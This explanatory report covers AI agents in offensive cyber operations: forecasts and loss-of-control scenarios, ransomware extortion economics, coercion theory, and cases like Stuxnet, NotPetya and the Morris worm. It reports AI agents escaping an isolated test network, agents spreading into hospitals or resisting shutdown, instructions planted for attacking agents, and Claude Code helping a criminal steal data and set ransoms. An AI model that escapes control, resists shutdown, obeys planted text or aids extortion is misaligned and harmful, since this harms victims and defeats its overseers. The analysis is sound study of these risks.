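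They estimate that HACCAs might become feasible between late 2028 and mid-2030. They extrapolated from the length of task that an AI system could complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a human professional would need. For software engineering, this length was 6 hours and 34 minutes in December 2025 and had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would reach a month of work, which they count as 192 hours, after about 4.9 doublings, in late 2028. For offensive cyber tasks, it was 1 hour and 20 minutes in mid-2025 and had been doubling about every eight months, which gives the later date. The researchers call this a "suggestive sketch" and warn that the trend may speed up or slow down.

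They describe three ways in which an operator could lose control:

- **Misalignment.** The agent pursues something other than its operator's goal. In their hypothetical example, an agent sent to disrupt a foreign military network spreads into civilian systems and shuts down hospitals.
- **Sabotage.** An enemy takes over the agent's instructions or memory and turns it on its operator.
- **Cascading failures.** Several agents, each working as designed, interact in ways that nobody foresaw and cause widespread outages.

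Sabotage is the control problem best supported by what is already possible. An attacking agent has to read whatever it finds on the victim's machines, and the victim can plant instructions there. In 2026, Sysdig reported that JADEPUFFER's agent read and responded to planted text. Dotterrer and colleagues call such attacks the foremost unsolved problem in the security of advanced models, and they cite a 2025 study that defeated 12 published defences, with success rates above 90 per cent against most of them. Lawful operators can keep an agent away from untrusted text at least some of the time, but intruders don't have that option.

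The evidence for cascading failures is the joint attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which came after the forecast. The forecasters had also imagined an agent escaping from an isolated test network, in a story set in 2029. OpenAI's agents escaped from theirs in 2026, although nothing published suggests that they could have survived if OpenAI had switched them off.

The researchers consider that last step difficult. To persist without an operator, an agent would have to pay for its own computing power or steal it, keep its goals, and resist every attempt to shut it down. They think early HACCAs are unlikely to manage this, but they still want governments to start researching shutdown mechanisms now, partly because such a mechanism has to withstand both the agent itself and enemies who want to trigger it.

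The forecast sets its threshold at tasks that a system completes half the time, and the researchers point out that reliability is much harder to achieve. If the required success rate rises from 50 to 80 per cent, the length of task that the same model could manage in December 2025 falls from 6 hours and 34 minutes to 55 minutes. In the nearer term, ordinary attackers who hand over a task as soon as an agent can sometimes manage it will be using agents that often fail inside other people's networks.

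## What unrecoverable data does to extortion

A gang that encrypts a victim's data for ransom is selling a chance to recover it. If AI agents often lose the decryption keys, recovery becomes less likely, and victims who know this should pay less or refuse to pay. Economists worked out most of the theory before AI agents existed, partly by comparing encrypted files to a kidnapped person.

### The most a victim would pay

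Suppose a victim has no backups and values the encrypted data at *V*. Paying the ransom, *R*, restores the data with probability *q*. On average, paying gains the victim *q* × *V*, so it is worthwhile only if

*q* × *V* > *R*

If the data is worth $1,000,000 and the attacker restores it 95 per cent of the time, the victim would pay at most $950,000. If the key no longer exists, as with Sicarii, the chance of recovery, *q*, is zero and any ransom is too much.

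Whether the victim pays depends on what they believe *q* to be. *Ransomware and Reputation* (Cartwright and Cartwright, 2019) uses the same rule with the believed probability in place of the true one. A victim who doesn't know that the attacker has lost the key may therefore still pay, while one who expects to be cheated may refuse even if the attacker has a working key.

The rule also assumes that paying is the only way to recover the data. If the victim has some chance *f* of recovering it without paying, from a backup or a free decryption tool, payment raises the chance of recovery by only *q* − *f*, and the condition becomes (*q* − *f*) × *V* > *R*. Attackers can therefore lose money through mistakes that lower *q* or raise *f*. JADEPUFFER's agent lowered *q* by discarding a key. The ransomware program VolkLocker raised *f* because its weak encryption sometimes allowed free decryption,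 according to *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) by Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments.

A low chance of recovery, *q*, limits the size of the ransom much more than it prevents payment. A victim whose data is worth $1,000,000 should pay a $50,000 demand if the chance of recovery is above 5 per cent.

### Backups

In *On the Economics of Ransomware*, Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags (2017) built what they believed was the first game-theoretic model of ransomware. Organisations choose how much effort, *b*, to put into backups, while the attacker chooses how hard to attack and what ransom, *R*, to demand. Each victim then decides whether to pay. More frequent backups reduce the work lost, so a victim that refuses to pay loses *L* ÷ *b*, where *L* is the loss at one unit of backup effort. Victims should pay if *R* is no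 higher than *L* ÷ *b*. If *L* is $1,000,000 and an organisation makes four units of effort, the attacker can charge at most $250,000.

In the model, payment always restores the data. Without that assumption, the limit becomes *q* × *L* ÷ *b*, or $125,000 in the example if half of all payments fail.

Unreliable attackers should also make organisations back up more. In the original model, an organisation that expects an affordable ransom plans its backups only for ordinary accidents such as broken disks, because it can always buy its data back from an attacker. If paying might not recover the data, even an organisation that intends to pay has a reason to make extra backups, which would reduce the ransom it would pay.

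Laszka and colleagues also ran the model with 100 organisations. When backups were very cheap, the organisations made so many that ransoms no longer covered the attacker's costs, and the attacks stopped. At somewhat higher backup costs, the organisations would still have done best by deterring the attacker together, but each saved money on its own backups and the attacks went ahead.

### The kidnapping game

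These rules give the most a victim would pay, but an attacker may have to settle for less. In 1977 the economist Reinhard Selten modelled the bargaining between a kidnapper and a hostage's family. Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright (2019), in *To pay or not*, adapted the model to ransomware:

1. The criminal decides whether to attack.
2. The criminal demands a ransom, *D*.
3. The victim offers an amount, *C*, which may be less than *D*.
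4. If the offer is too low, the criminal may destroy the files in anger. The probability is *a* × (1 − *C* ÷ *D*), where *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how aggressive the victim believes the criminal to be.
5. If the files survive, the criminal either takes the offer and releases them, or destroys them and gets nothing.
6. The police may catch the criminal.

The solution starts from the end. At step 5 a criminal who thinks only about money accepts any offer that covers the cost of releasing the files. The victim knows this and would offer very little, were it not for the danger at step 4. The best demand is the largest one that the victim will meet in full to avoid that danger. Ignoring the small chance of arrest, it is

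*D* = *V* × *a* ÷ (1 + *a*)

If *a* is zero, the threat isn't credible and the ransom is zero. If *a* is 0.5, the criminal can get a third of *V*, or about $333,000 in the example. The most aggressive criminal in this model gets no more than half of *V*.

Selten's game leaves out the possibility that the victim pays and still loses the files. Cartwright and colleagues added it because decrypting many different files is technically difficult and often goes wrong. The best demand then falls in proportion to *q*. With *a* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.95, it is about $317,000. Some victims are also no longer worth attacking, because the smaller ransom would not cover the cost of dealing with them.

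A criminal therefore gains from destroying the files of victims who refuse to pay, but loses if the files of those who pay are destroyed too. The most profitable reputation is "tough but fair". An agent that loses the key makes the files unrecoverable for everyone, so victims have no reason to pay. Even a criminal who returns files only to those who pay may struggle to earn that reputation. Cartwright and colleagues point out that a victim who posts on a forum will probably say only that the files are gone, without explaining how the bargaining went.

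They also considered a criminal who can take the money and deliberately withhold the files. If returning files takes any effort and arrest is unlikely, a criminal who expects no future victims will cheat. Victims will expect this and refuse to pay. The criminal has a reason to return the files only if he expects to collect later ransoms.

### A market for lemons

Most victims know little about the group attacking them. Suppose 70 per cent of attackers restore data 95 per cent of the time, the other 30 per cent have lost their keys, and victims can't tell which kind they face. The average chance of recovery, *q*, is then 0.7 × 0.95, or 0.665, so a victim with data worth $1,000,000 would pay at most $665,000. Because other attackers lost their keys, the most a reliable gang can charge falls from $950,000 to $665,000, and attackers who can't restore the data can charge the same amount.

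George Akerlof described this problem for used cars in his 1970 article "The Market for 'Lemons'", named after American slang for bad cars. Buyers who can't recognise a lemon will pay only what an average car is worth. Some owners of good cars then refuse to sell, which makes the average car worse and lowers the price further, and in the worst case nobody trades at all. If half the reliable gangs in the example gave up, *q* would fall to about 0.51 and the ceiling to about $512,000.

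The owner of a good used car can keep driving it if the price is too low, but a ransomware gang has no use for a decryption key except to sell it, so $665,000 is still much better than nothing. Reliable gangs would leave the market only if the lower price didn't cover their costs or if they could earn more another way.

Gangs are more likely to stop trying to be reliable. Cartwright and Cartwright show that if victims judge all ransomware alike, no gang gains by returning files, because doing so costs something and doesn't change what the next victim believes. If every gang therefore stops returning files, *q* falls to zero and victims have no reason to pay. The result reverses if victims judge each gang separately and one broken promise ends all trust in it. In an example where returning files costs little, a gang should then keep its promises unless it values income from the next victim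 at only a few per cent of income from the current one.

Reliable gangs therefore have good reason to distinguish themselves from the others. They can use a recognisable name and build a record that victims can find online. Cartwright and Cartwright also expect reliable gangs to try to eliminate rivals who damage that record, and expect rivals to try to imitate them. A ransomware service could require its partners to use its encryption program, and could expel anyone who lets an agent write a new one.

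A gang can also prove itself to one victim at a time by decrypting a sample file. If the sample works, the victim learns that the key probably exists, and the ceiling rises back towards $950,000. An attacker without the key should fail the test, although one who copied the file before encrypting it could send back the copy. A small sample can also mislead. VECT, for example, could decrypt only small files. The most informative sample is a large file that the attacker is unlikely to have copied.

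A gang's name helps victims only if they have heard of it, and the number of unfamiliar gangs has recently grown. The ten largest groups accounted for 71.1 per cent of the victims that gangs posted on their websites in the first quarter of 2026, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026). By the third quarter their share was below half, according to Davison's *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (2026). These shares change quickly, so the market may become concentrated again, but until it does, more victims have to guess from how gangs behave on average.

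### Why careless attackers can stay in business

The lemons argument depends on victims learning that payment often fails, which can take a long time. Sicarii, for example, claimed to have collected ransoms before anyone publicly reported its fault. First-time victims may also be too hopeful. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, writes in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) that they are unlikely to grasp how probable a bad outcome is, and may not want to.

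Cartwright and Cartwright simulated this delay. Their simulated criminal met 1,000 victims in turn, and each victim judged the criminal by what had happened to the last few people who paid. If returning files cost little and the criminal was patient, always returning them earned the most. They then raised the cost of returning files to a tenth of the highest value that any victim placed on them, and made the criminal discount future income by 10 per cent per victim. Never returning files then usually earned the most, because the criminal could collect ransoms while victims were still learning that payment didn't get files back. Returning files earned more only over a longer period.

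An attacker who plans a single campaign won't be around for that longer period. "Lone Wolf" was the largest category in Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, at 17 per cent, ahead of the data thieves ShinyHunters at 12 per cent. Lone attackers without a gang's name have little reputation to lose, and an agent lets them do work that used to require a team.

Attacks are also becoming so cheap that attackers can profit even if few victims pay. Many attackers buy access to a network from someone who has already broken in. Chainalysis, citing the security company Darkweb IQ, reports that the average price of such access fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. The median ransom payment in 2025 was $59,556. If access were the only expense, one such payment would cover about 135 break-ins, so an attacker could profit with fewer than 1 per cent of victims paying. Attackers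 also have to pay for money laundering and for computing power, unless they steal it. But a careless operator could charge much less than the median and still make money, and a victim whose data is worth $1,000,000 would gain on average by paying $59,556 for even a 6 per cent chance of recovering it.

Similarly, in the backup model of Laszka and colleagues, organisations can't realistically deter attacks that are cheap enough by making more backups, though the backups still reduce their losses. Cheap attacks can pay well. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes the ransomware group Akira's approach as low-cost and high-volume, with lower demands than usual but an above-average share of victims paying.

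### Extortion that needs no key

Attackers who can't be trusted to provide working decryption keys can threaten to publish data instead. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who did this with Claude Code. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal didn't encrypt any data, so the agent had no decryption key to lose.

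Claude helped break into the networks and decided which data to take. It analysed the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes for each victim with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Claude also drew up other plans for making money, such as selling the data or blackmailing the people described in it. Anthropic banned the accounts involved, and does not report whether any victim paid.

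The agent's work is valuable in the kidnapping model because a criminal who doesn't know *V* has to set a price for the average victim, and some victims who value their files less refuse to pay. Cartwright and colleagues noted in 2019 that an attacker could estimate *V* more closely by reading the victim's files. An agent can do this quickly for every victim. Agents may therefore help extortionists set prices even if they make recovery less reliable. By the first half of 2026, the incident-response company Arete (2026) was seeing gangs increasingly use AI to find the most damaging material in stolen data.

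Other gangs are also relying less on encryption. Unit 42's *Out of the Crypt* (2026) reports that attackers used encryption in 78 per cent of the extortion cases the firm handled in 2025, down from around 90 per cent or more. In 2026 Anthropic described suspected ShinyHunters affiliates who stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and posted it on a public website to press the company to pay. Another criminal, GTG-50020, took about 26 gigabytes from one victim and hoped to make $1.5 million to $2.5 million through extortion or by selling the data.

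The lemons problem also applies to paying to prevent publication, and it is harder to solve there because no sample can prove that an attacker has deleted the data. Many advisers used to trust the LockBit gang to delete stolen data, reasoning that it had a financial interest in keeping its word. When police took over its systems in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but according to Coveware, a separate criminal group turned out to still have samples and the names of the victims.

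Victims seem to have learned from such cases. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25 per cent of victims paid after the CL0P gang's first mass data theft, in early 2021. In the third quarter of 2025, 19 per cent of Coveware's clients paid when the attacker had only stolen data, according to TechRadar's *The end of ransomware*. In the second quarter of 2026, 15 per cent did.

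Victims who do pay can pay a great deal. Silent Ransom, a group that phones employees and pretends to be technical support, got several very large payments from law firms in that quarter. In October, Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) forecast that such campaigns would eventually affect most of the 100 leading US law firms. Switching to publication is therefore attractive to attackers who can find very sensitive secrets, but less so to those who happen to break into a company with no embarrassing secrets.

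### What victims pay, and what they get back

If falling trust is hurting ransomware, the share of victims who pay should fall, and it has. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports Chainalysis figures of 78.9 per cent in 2022, 72.2 per cent in 2023 and 63.8 per cent in 2024. Chainalysis estimates that about 28 per cent paid in 2025. The drop from 2024 to 2025 is probably exaggerated, because the number of attacks comes from gangs' own claims, and several gangs reposted old victims or copied them from other gangs in 2025.

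Companies that handle cases directly also report low payment rates. Coveware's overall rate was 23 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 and reached a record low in the second quarter of 2026. The security company GuidePoint handled 29 negotiations in the third quarter of 2026, and just under 21 per cent of those clients paid, compared with 50 per cent of 18 clients a year earlier. Hinton (2026) calculates in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* that this is about six paying clients, too few to establish much alone.

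Total revenue has held up better. Chainalysis traced $820 million in ransom payments in 2025, down 8 per cent from $892 million in 2024, and expects later discoveries to bring the total close to or above $900 million. TRM Labs, another company that analyses cryptocurrency payments, estimates the 2025 total at about $850 million, roughly unchanged, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026). Attackers claimed 50 per cent more victims in 2025, so they earned less per claimed victim. The number of attacks has kept rising since, with a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, according to Pogorelec's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026).

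Prices don't show the general decline that the lemons argument predicts. Chainalysis found that the median payment more than quadrupled in 2025, from $12,738 to $59,556. In Coveware's cases, the median halved to $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, while the average rose 176 per cent to about $1.9 million because of the law firms. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware, found lower median demands and payments. Average payments can rise even when trust is falling, because the victims who still pay tend to be those with the most to lose, so *q* is hard to infer from prices.

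Direct evidence on *q* is older. Cartwright and Cartwright cite a 2018 survey of attacks run by people, not agents, in which victims who paid recovered their data around half the time. They add that it was unclear whether half of the criminals always returned files or most criminals sometimes did. For a victim deciding whether to pay an unknown gang, either case gives a *q* of about 0.5, well below the 0.665 in the example.

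The outcome can be unpredictable even when the program is reliable. In January 2020, Coveware was negotiating with attackers who used Dharma, ransomware with a fairly good record at the time. The attackers disappeared for several weeks, then said that a virus had sickened their whole team and that some members could no longer deliver anything. Coveware thought this was an excuse until the COVID-19 pandemic spread a few months later.

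### Whether agents explain any of this

The falling payment rates can't be attributed to agents. Most of the decline that Chainalysis measured happened before the end of 2025, and JADEPUFFER's attack came in late June 2026. Chainalysis gives other reasons, including better responses by victims, closer attention from regulators, and police action against gangs and the services that launder their money. The fall in payments for stolen data also suggests that lost keys aren't the cause, because those attacks don't involve keys.

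Agents are probably still too rare in ransomware to change the average much. If agents carried out 1 per cent of attacks and lost every key, while all other attackers restored data 95 per cent of the time, *q* would fall from 0.95 to about 0.94 and the ceiling in the example would drop by $9,500. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, found that AI-enabled attacks became more visible in the first half of 2026 but mostly added to established methods. A few famous failures could affect victims' beliefs more than their number justifies, but nobody has measured this.

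There is more evidence that AI has lowered attackers' costs. Darkweb IQ attributes the falling price of network access partly to AI-assisted tools and the spread of stolen passwords. Lower costs work against the lemons effect because cheaper attacks remain profitable when fewer victims pay.

### Who gains and who loses

Victims of a careless attacker lose the most, because they can't get their data back whether or not they pay, and those who pay lose the ransom too.

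Mistrust can also hurt victims of a reliable gang. Suppose the gang demands $800,000 for data worth $1,000,000. A victim who knew that *q* was 0.95 would pay and lose $850,000 on average, counting the remaining risk to the data. A victim who believes that *q* is 0.665 refuses and loses the full $1,000,000, or $150,000 more. If the gang lowers its demand to $600,000 in response to mistrust, the victim pays and is $200,000 better off than at the original price. So current victims can gain from other attackers' carelessness, but only if the gang holding their data cuts its price far enough.

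Future victims benefit if extortion becomes less profitable and some attackers give up. Laszka and colleagues cite research which found that concessions to terrorist kidnappers led to substantially more kidnappings, and they expect something similar for ransomware. The benefit will be small if attackers hit more organisations or publish more data. Lower ransoms also leave most of the harm in place. In the Sophos survey, the average cost of recovering from an attack, not counting any ransom, rose 11 per cent to $1.7 million.

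Careful gangs lose because they have to demand smaller ransoms, spend more on proving they can restore data, or both. Careless attackers gain for as long as victims mistake them for careful ones. After that, they have to change their name, fix the fault that makes data unrecoverable, or switch to another kind of extortion.

Warnings about particular programs help both victims and careful gangs. Halcyon's advice not to pay Sicarii kept victims from paying for nothing. But if researchers could identify every attacker in the faulty 30 per cent, victims would know that the remaining gangs had working keys, and those gangs could again charge up to $950,000. A general warning that ransomware gangs often fail to return data would reduce payments to all of them, but some victims who believed it would lose data they could have bought back.

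## Deterrence and coercion when the attacker cannot stop or undo the damage

A ransomware victim has a reason to pay only if paying makes recovery more likely. Governments face a similar choice when a rival threatens them with bombing, sanctions or a cyberattack. Both are cases of coercion, which means threatening harm to get someone to do something or refrain from doing it.

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that the threat "One more step and I shoot" works only with the unspoken assurance "And if you stop I won't". Without that assurance, the person facing the gun gains nothing by stopping. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, builds on this point.

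### When a target gives in

Suppose a target expects damage *H* with probability *p* if it refuses a demand, and with probability *s* if it complies. Complying costs *c*. The target should comply if

*c* < (*p* − *s*) × *H*

Suppose the attack would do 100 units of damage and complying would mean a loss of 30. If the chance of damage is 0.8 when the target refuses (*p*) and 0.1 when it complies (*s*), complying prevents an expected 70 units of damage, so the target complies. If *s* is 0.6, complying prevents only 20, so the target refuses, even though refusing is just as dangerous as before. The rule for paying a ransom has the same form, but uses the chances of recovery instead of the chances of damage.

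A coercer who responds to a refusal with a more frightening threat may therefore gain nothing. Releasing more agents might raise *p* from 0.8 to 0.95, but if it also raises *s* from 0.6 to 0.75, the difference is still 0.2. Threatening worse damage can make up for a weak assurance, since with a difference of 0.2 the target would comply once the damage exceeded 150. But if *s* equals *p*, the target would not comply however severe the threatened damage was.

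### Why assurances fail

The United States has the world's strongest armed forces but often fails at coercion. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) cites three counts that put the success rate of its threats at 18, 29 and 31 per cent. Pauly attributes the failures to an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a threat more believable tend to make the promise not to punish a target that complies less believable. According to the abstract of Pauly's earlier article, reproduced in the Watson Institute's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), targets "fear that punishment may be unavoidable" and look for signs that it isn't.

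Iraq in the 1990s is one of Pauly's examples. Saddam Hussein made concessions on weapons inspections, then concluded that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. He told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In the terms used above, he believed *s* had risen to equal *p*, so he stopped cooperating.

Cebul and colleagues tested part of this argument by asking a representative sample of US citizens how they would respond to a hypothetical dispute with China. Making China more powerful in the scenario made its threats more credible but its assurances less credible. A record of restraint after past concessions made the assurances more credible. The result shows that people consider both a threat and the assurance that comes with it, though the respondents were members of the public answering a survey, not leaders in a crisis.

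Scholars disagree about how often assurances matter. Kydd and McManus argue in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (2017) that threats are widely useful, while assurances are necessary only when war would result without them, for instance because power is shifting between the two sides. Pauly thinks every coercive threat needs an assurance. Much of the disagreement comes from what they count as an assurance. Kydd and McManus modelled promises that leaders make openly and would be punished at home for breaking, whereas Pauly includes the unspoken "if you stop I won't". Neither a criminal gang nor a state that denies its cyberattacks has voters who would punish a broken promise, so they mostly cannot give the kind of assurance that Kydd and McManus studied.

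Even a coercer who sincerely intends to spare a target that complies can lose control of the punishment. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's book, describes the German attack on Rotterdam in 1940. The local commander threatened to destroy the city from the air and made the threat more credible by ordering bombers to prepare. The city surrendered, but the order to call off the raid reached the air base late, and the bombers dropped sixty tons of explosives.

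An operator who wants to call off an AI agent could have the same difficulty, because the order has to reach every running copy and each copy has to obey it. If copies are running inside the victim's network, the victim's most natural defence is to disconnect its machines, which may also cut the copies off from the order to stop. A victim that knows this will put *s* well above zero even if it trusts the operator completely.

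Pauly also applies the theory to WannaCry, the ransomware that hackers linked to North Korea released in May 2017. It hit 230,000 computers in 150 countries and demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. After a week only about 300 victims, a little over 0.1 per cent, had paid, for a total of about $95,000. The hackers made little effort to restore files, and Pauly concludes that victims refused to pay because they had no assurance of getting their files back.

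That is probably part of the explanation, but some victims had backups, and others may have cared little about what was on the machine. Pauly's other ransomware example, NotPetya, is weaker because its ransom demand was a cover for sabotage, so the small sum its makers collected is not evidence about assurance.

### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling (1980) also argued in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that loss of control can strengthen a threat. Nuclear powers had trouble making credible threats, because nobody would sensibly choose a war that would destroy both sides. Schelling's solution was a threat in which the final decision is "not altogether under the threatener's control". A government can enter a crisis in which false alarms, panic and misunderstandings make war more likely, and leave the other side to decide whether to continue. It then doesn't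 need to claim that it would deliberately start a nuclear war over a minor dispute.

In one of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who floors the accelerator and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker would find it hard to believe that the driver would crash on purpose, but can easily imagine an accident at that speed. The hitchhiker needs time to understand and comply, and the car may crash before then. The driver can accept this risk only because it is moderate and ends when the car slows down.

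Schelling also put the point mathematically. Suppose the chance of harm despite compliance is a fixed fraction, *a*, of the chance of harm after a refusal, as with a watchdog that bites some innocent passers-by as well as burglars. Then *s* = *a* × *p*, and the target's condition becomes

*c* < (1 − *a*) × *p* × *H*

With damage of 100 and a cost of 30, no threat works if *a* is 0.7 or more, because *p* can't exceed 1. In the two examples above, *a* was 0.125 and 0.75.

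The coercer may also suffer from an accident. Suppose it gains 1 if the target complies safely and loses 4 if the harm happens anyway. Let *p* be the chance of harm if the target refuses, and *a* the share of that risk that remains if it complies. If *a* is 0.5, the threat is worth making only when *p* is below 0.4, but the target gives in only when *p* is above 0.6, so no value of *p* works for the coercer. If *a* is 0.1, the target gives in once *p* passes about 0.33, and the threat is worth making at any value of *p*. An uncontrolled threat can therefore work if compliance removes most of the risk.

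A state could try to coerce a rival by placing AI agents in its electricity network during a crisis and admitting that it can't fully predict them. The longer the crisis lasted, the more likely a blackout would become. The rival would have a reason to settle if the state could reliably withdraw the agents afterwards. If the agents kept running after a settlement, the rival would have made concessions and still faced the risk of a blackout.

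The comparison with nuclear war is imperfect, because both sides know that a nuclear war would also devastate the side that threatened it, while a blackout in the rival's country might do the attacker very little harm. The attacker would then have less to lose by carrying out the threat, but also less reason to work hard at ending the risk, and the rival would notice that.

According to RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5*, a discussion among scholars of international security, Schelling's strategy assumes that inadvertent war is a strong possibility. If leaders believe they can always stop in time, there is no risk to exploit. The incidents of July 2026, in which AI companies' own agents attacked outsiders, would make that belief harder to defend when AI agents are involved.

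Uncontrolled risk can also restrain the side making the threat. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) models a conflict in which a defender chooses how heavily to arm, a challenger decides whether to seize something, and the defender decides whether to fight. Any ordinary war in the model might accidentally turn nuclear, and the danger grows the longer it lasts. In one numerical example, the chance of a nuclear ending is 20 per cent when the two sides are evenly matched, but about 8 per cent when the defender has a 90 per cent chance of winning, because lopsided wars end sooner.

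The nuclear risk makes war worse for both sides in this model. This helps deterrence if the challenger was unsure whether a war would be worth fighting, but undermines it if the challenger was unsure whether the defender would fight at all, because the defender now has more to fear. Schram adds that states may act more aggressively to finish a war quickly, and suggests this as one reason the Soviet Union suppressed the Hungarian uprising so decisively in 1956.

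The model is about nuclear weapons, but a similar problem could arise with agents. A victim state that expects retaliation to set off more uncontrolled attacks may decide not to retaliate, and an attacker who foresees this has less to fear. An attacker worried about its own agents drifting might likewise prefer one quick, heavy strike to a long campaign.

### Stuxnet

Attackers lost control of their code long before they had AI agents, and two cases give some idea of whether the risk of losing control restrains them. Stuxnet, discovered in June 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither government has officially acknowledged it.

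Stuxnet's makers took considerable trouble to limit the harm. The worm copied itself from one Windows computer to another, but it sabotaged machinery only when it found a particular arrangement of Siemens industrial controllers. It was also built to stop spreading after 24 June 2012. By late September 2010, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. Owners elsewhere had to clean their machines, but Stuxnet is not known to have wrecked equipment outside Iran.

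The narrow trigger limited the damage more than the end date, which was still two years away when researchers found the program. The trigger was fixed code, so the program's makers could test it in advance. An AI agent told to disable a rival's centrifuges would have to judge whether it had found the right ones, unless the operator put a similar check outside the model.

Stuxnet shows that a state can restrain itself, but it is weak evidence about whether fear of punishment deters attackers, since no court has tried anyone for making it. Its spread brought it to the attention of security companies, which published analyses of it. Losing control of a program can therefore harm an attacker who depends on secrecy, even if no one is prosecuted.

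### NotPetya

NotPetya had no comparable restraints. On 27 June 2017 its makers released it through an update to M.E.Doc, tax software that many Ukrainian businesses used. Once inside a company, it spread by itself between machines, including over the internal networks that linked Ukrainian offices to headquarters abroad. It crippled the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and FedEx's European delivery business. The White House later put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

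It also spread back to Russia, where the oil company Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz reported attacks. Rosneft said its production continued. The infections in Russia are the best evidence that the damage went further than the makers wanted, since a Russian military unit had little reason to attack a Russian state oil company. It is less clear whether the makers wanted the losses in the rest of the world. Anyone who releases a self-spreading wiper into companies with foreign offices can foresee that it will reach other countries, and some analysts think the attackers accepted those losses as a way to show that doing business in Ukraine was dangerous.

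Punishment for NotPetya came slowly. In February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack, the British and American governments publicly blamed the Russian military, and several allies joined them. The US Treasury imposed sanctions the next month. In October 2020 American prosecutors announced charges against six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over NotPetya and other attacks, but none of the six has stood trial.

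These penalties were small beside $10 billion of damage, and they did not end the unit's attacks. Russia's later record on containing damage is mixed. In June 2022 Microsoft reported that Russia had been careful to confine its wipers to networks inside Ukraine during the full-scale invasion. But on the day the invasion began, an attack on the satellite company Viasat also disabled modems across Europe and cut off remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines. Russia may have become more careful because NotPetya had been embarrassing, because it feared a direct conflict with NATO in 2022, or because its aims had changed, so it is hard to credit the indictments in particular.

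Stuxnet and NotPetya suggest that a state limits its attacks when it has its own reasons to, such as secrecy or fear of a wider war, and that other countries' courts add little restraint.

### Criminals, and attackers who cannot stop

Criminals have less protection than GRU officers, and some have reacted to the attention that an oversized attack brings. Soon after DarkSide's attack on Colonial Pipeline, at least two major Russian-language crime forums banned advertisements for ransomware. DarkSide announced that it was closing, and in June 2021 the US Department of Justice recovered 63.7 bitcoin of the ransom. But ransomware gangs recruited elsewhere, and a group that many researchers consider DarkSide's successor appeared within months.

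Fear can influence criminals, but in this case it did so only after the damage was done, which is too late if an agent has already destroyed the data.

The same difficulty affects a government that tries to stop an attack in progress. Suppose it threatens to retaliate unless the attacks on its hospitals end within an hour. If the attacking state can't recall its agents, it will suffer the retaliation whatever it decides. A threat can still influence what the state controls, such as whether it launches more agents or reveals how to find those already running. But deterrence has to work before the launch to prevent the original damage.

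Schelling argued that a state that threatens certain war against an enemy who turns out to be unable to stop must either start the war or lose its credibility. Threatening a moderate risk of war is safer if the state has misjudged the enemy's "ability to control his own agents, allies, or commanders". If the risk of general war is one in twenty, the odds are nineteen to one that both sides survive the mistake. A government facing an attacker's runaway AI agents might choose a limited response for the same reason.

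### The Morris worm

An operator whose agent causes more damage than intended might say that nobody ordered the extra damage. A court dealt with a similar claim more than thirty years ago. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) onto the early internet. Morris said he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security without interfering with anyone's work.

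The worm checked each computer for an existing copy and normally stayed away if it found one. Morris worried that administrators would fake a positive result, so he made the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. That decision caused the damage, because he badly underestimated how often the worm would check. Computers filled up with copies and crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres.

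When Morris saw what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm. The network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which at the time applied to anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued on appeal that prosecutors also had to prove that he intended the loss. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the court held that "intentionally" applied only to the access, and it upheld the conviction. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

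### "The agent did it"

The ruling makes it harder for a criminal to escape liability by blaming an agent. Someone who sends an agent into a company's network without permission has intended the access, and under the reasoning in *Morris* that is enough, even if they did not intend the damage. Congress has since rewritten the law to grade the offence. Causing damage intentionally carries the heaviest penalties, and causing it recklessly carries lighter ones. Causing it neither intentionally nor recklessly is still a crime if the access was intentional. A criminal might therefore get a shorter sentence if the damage was the agent's mistake, but prosecutors could argue that it is reckless to give an untested agent full control of a stranger's database.

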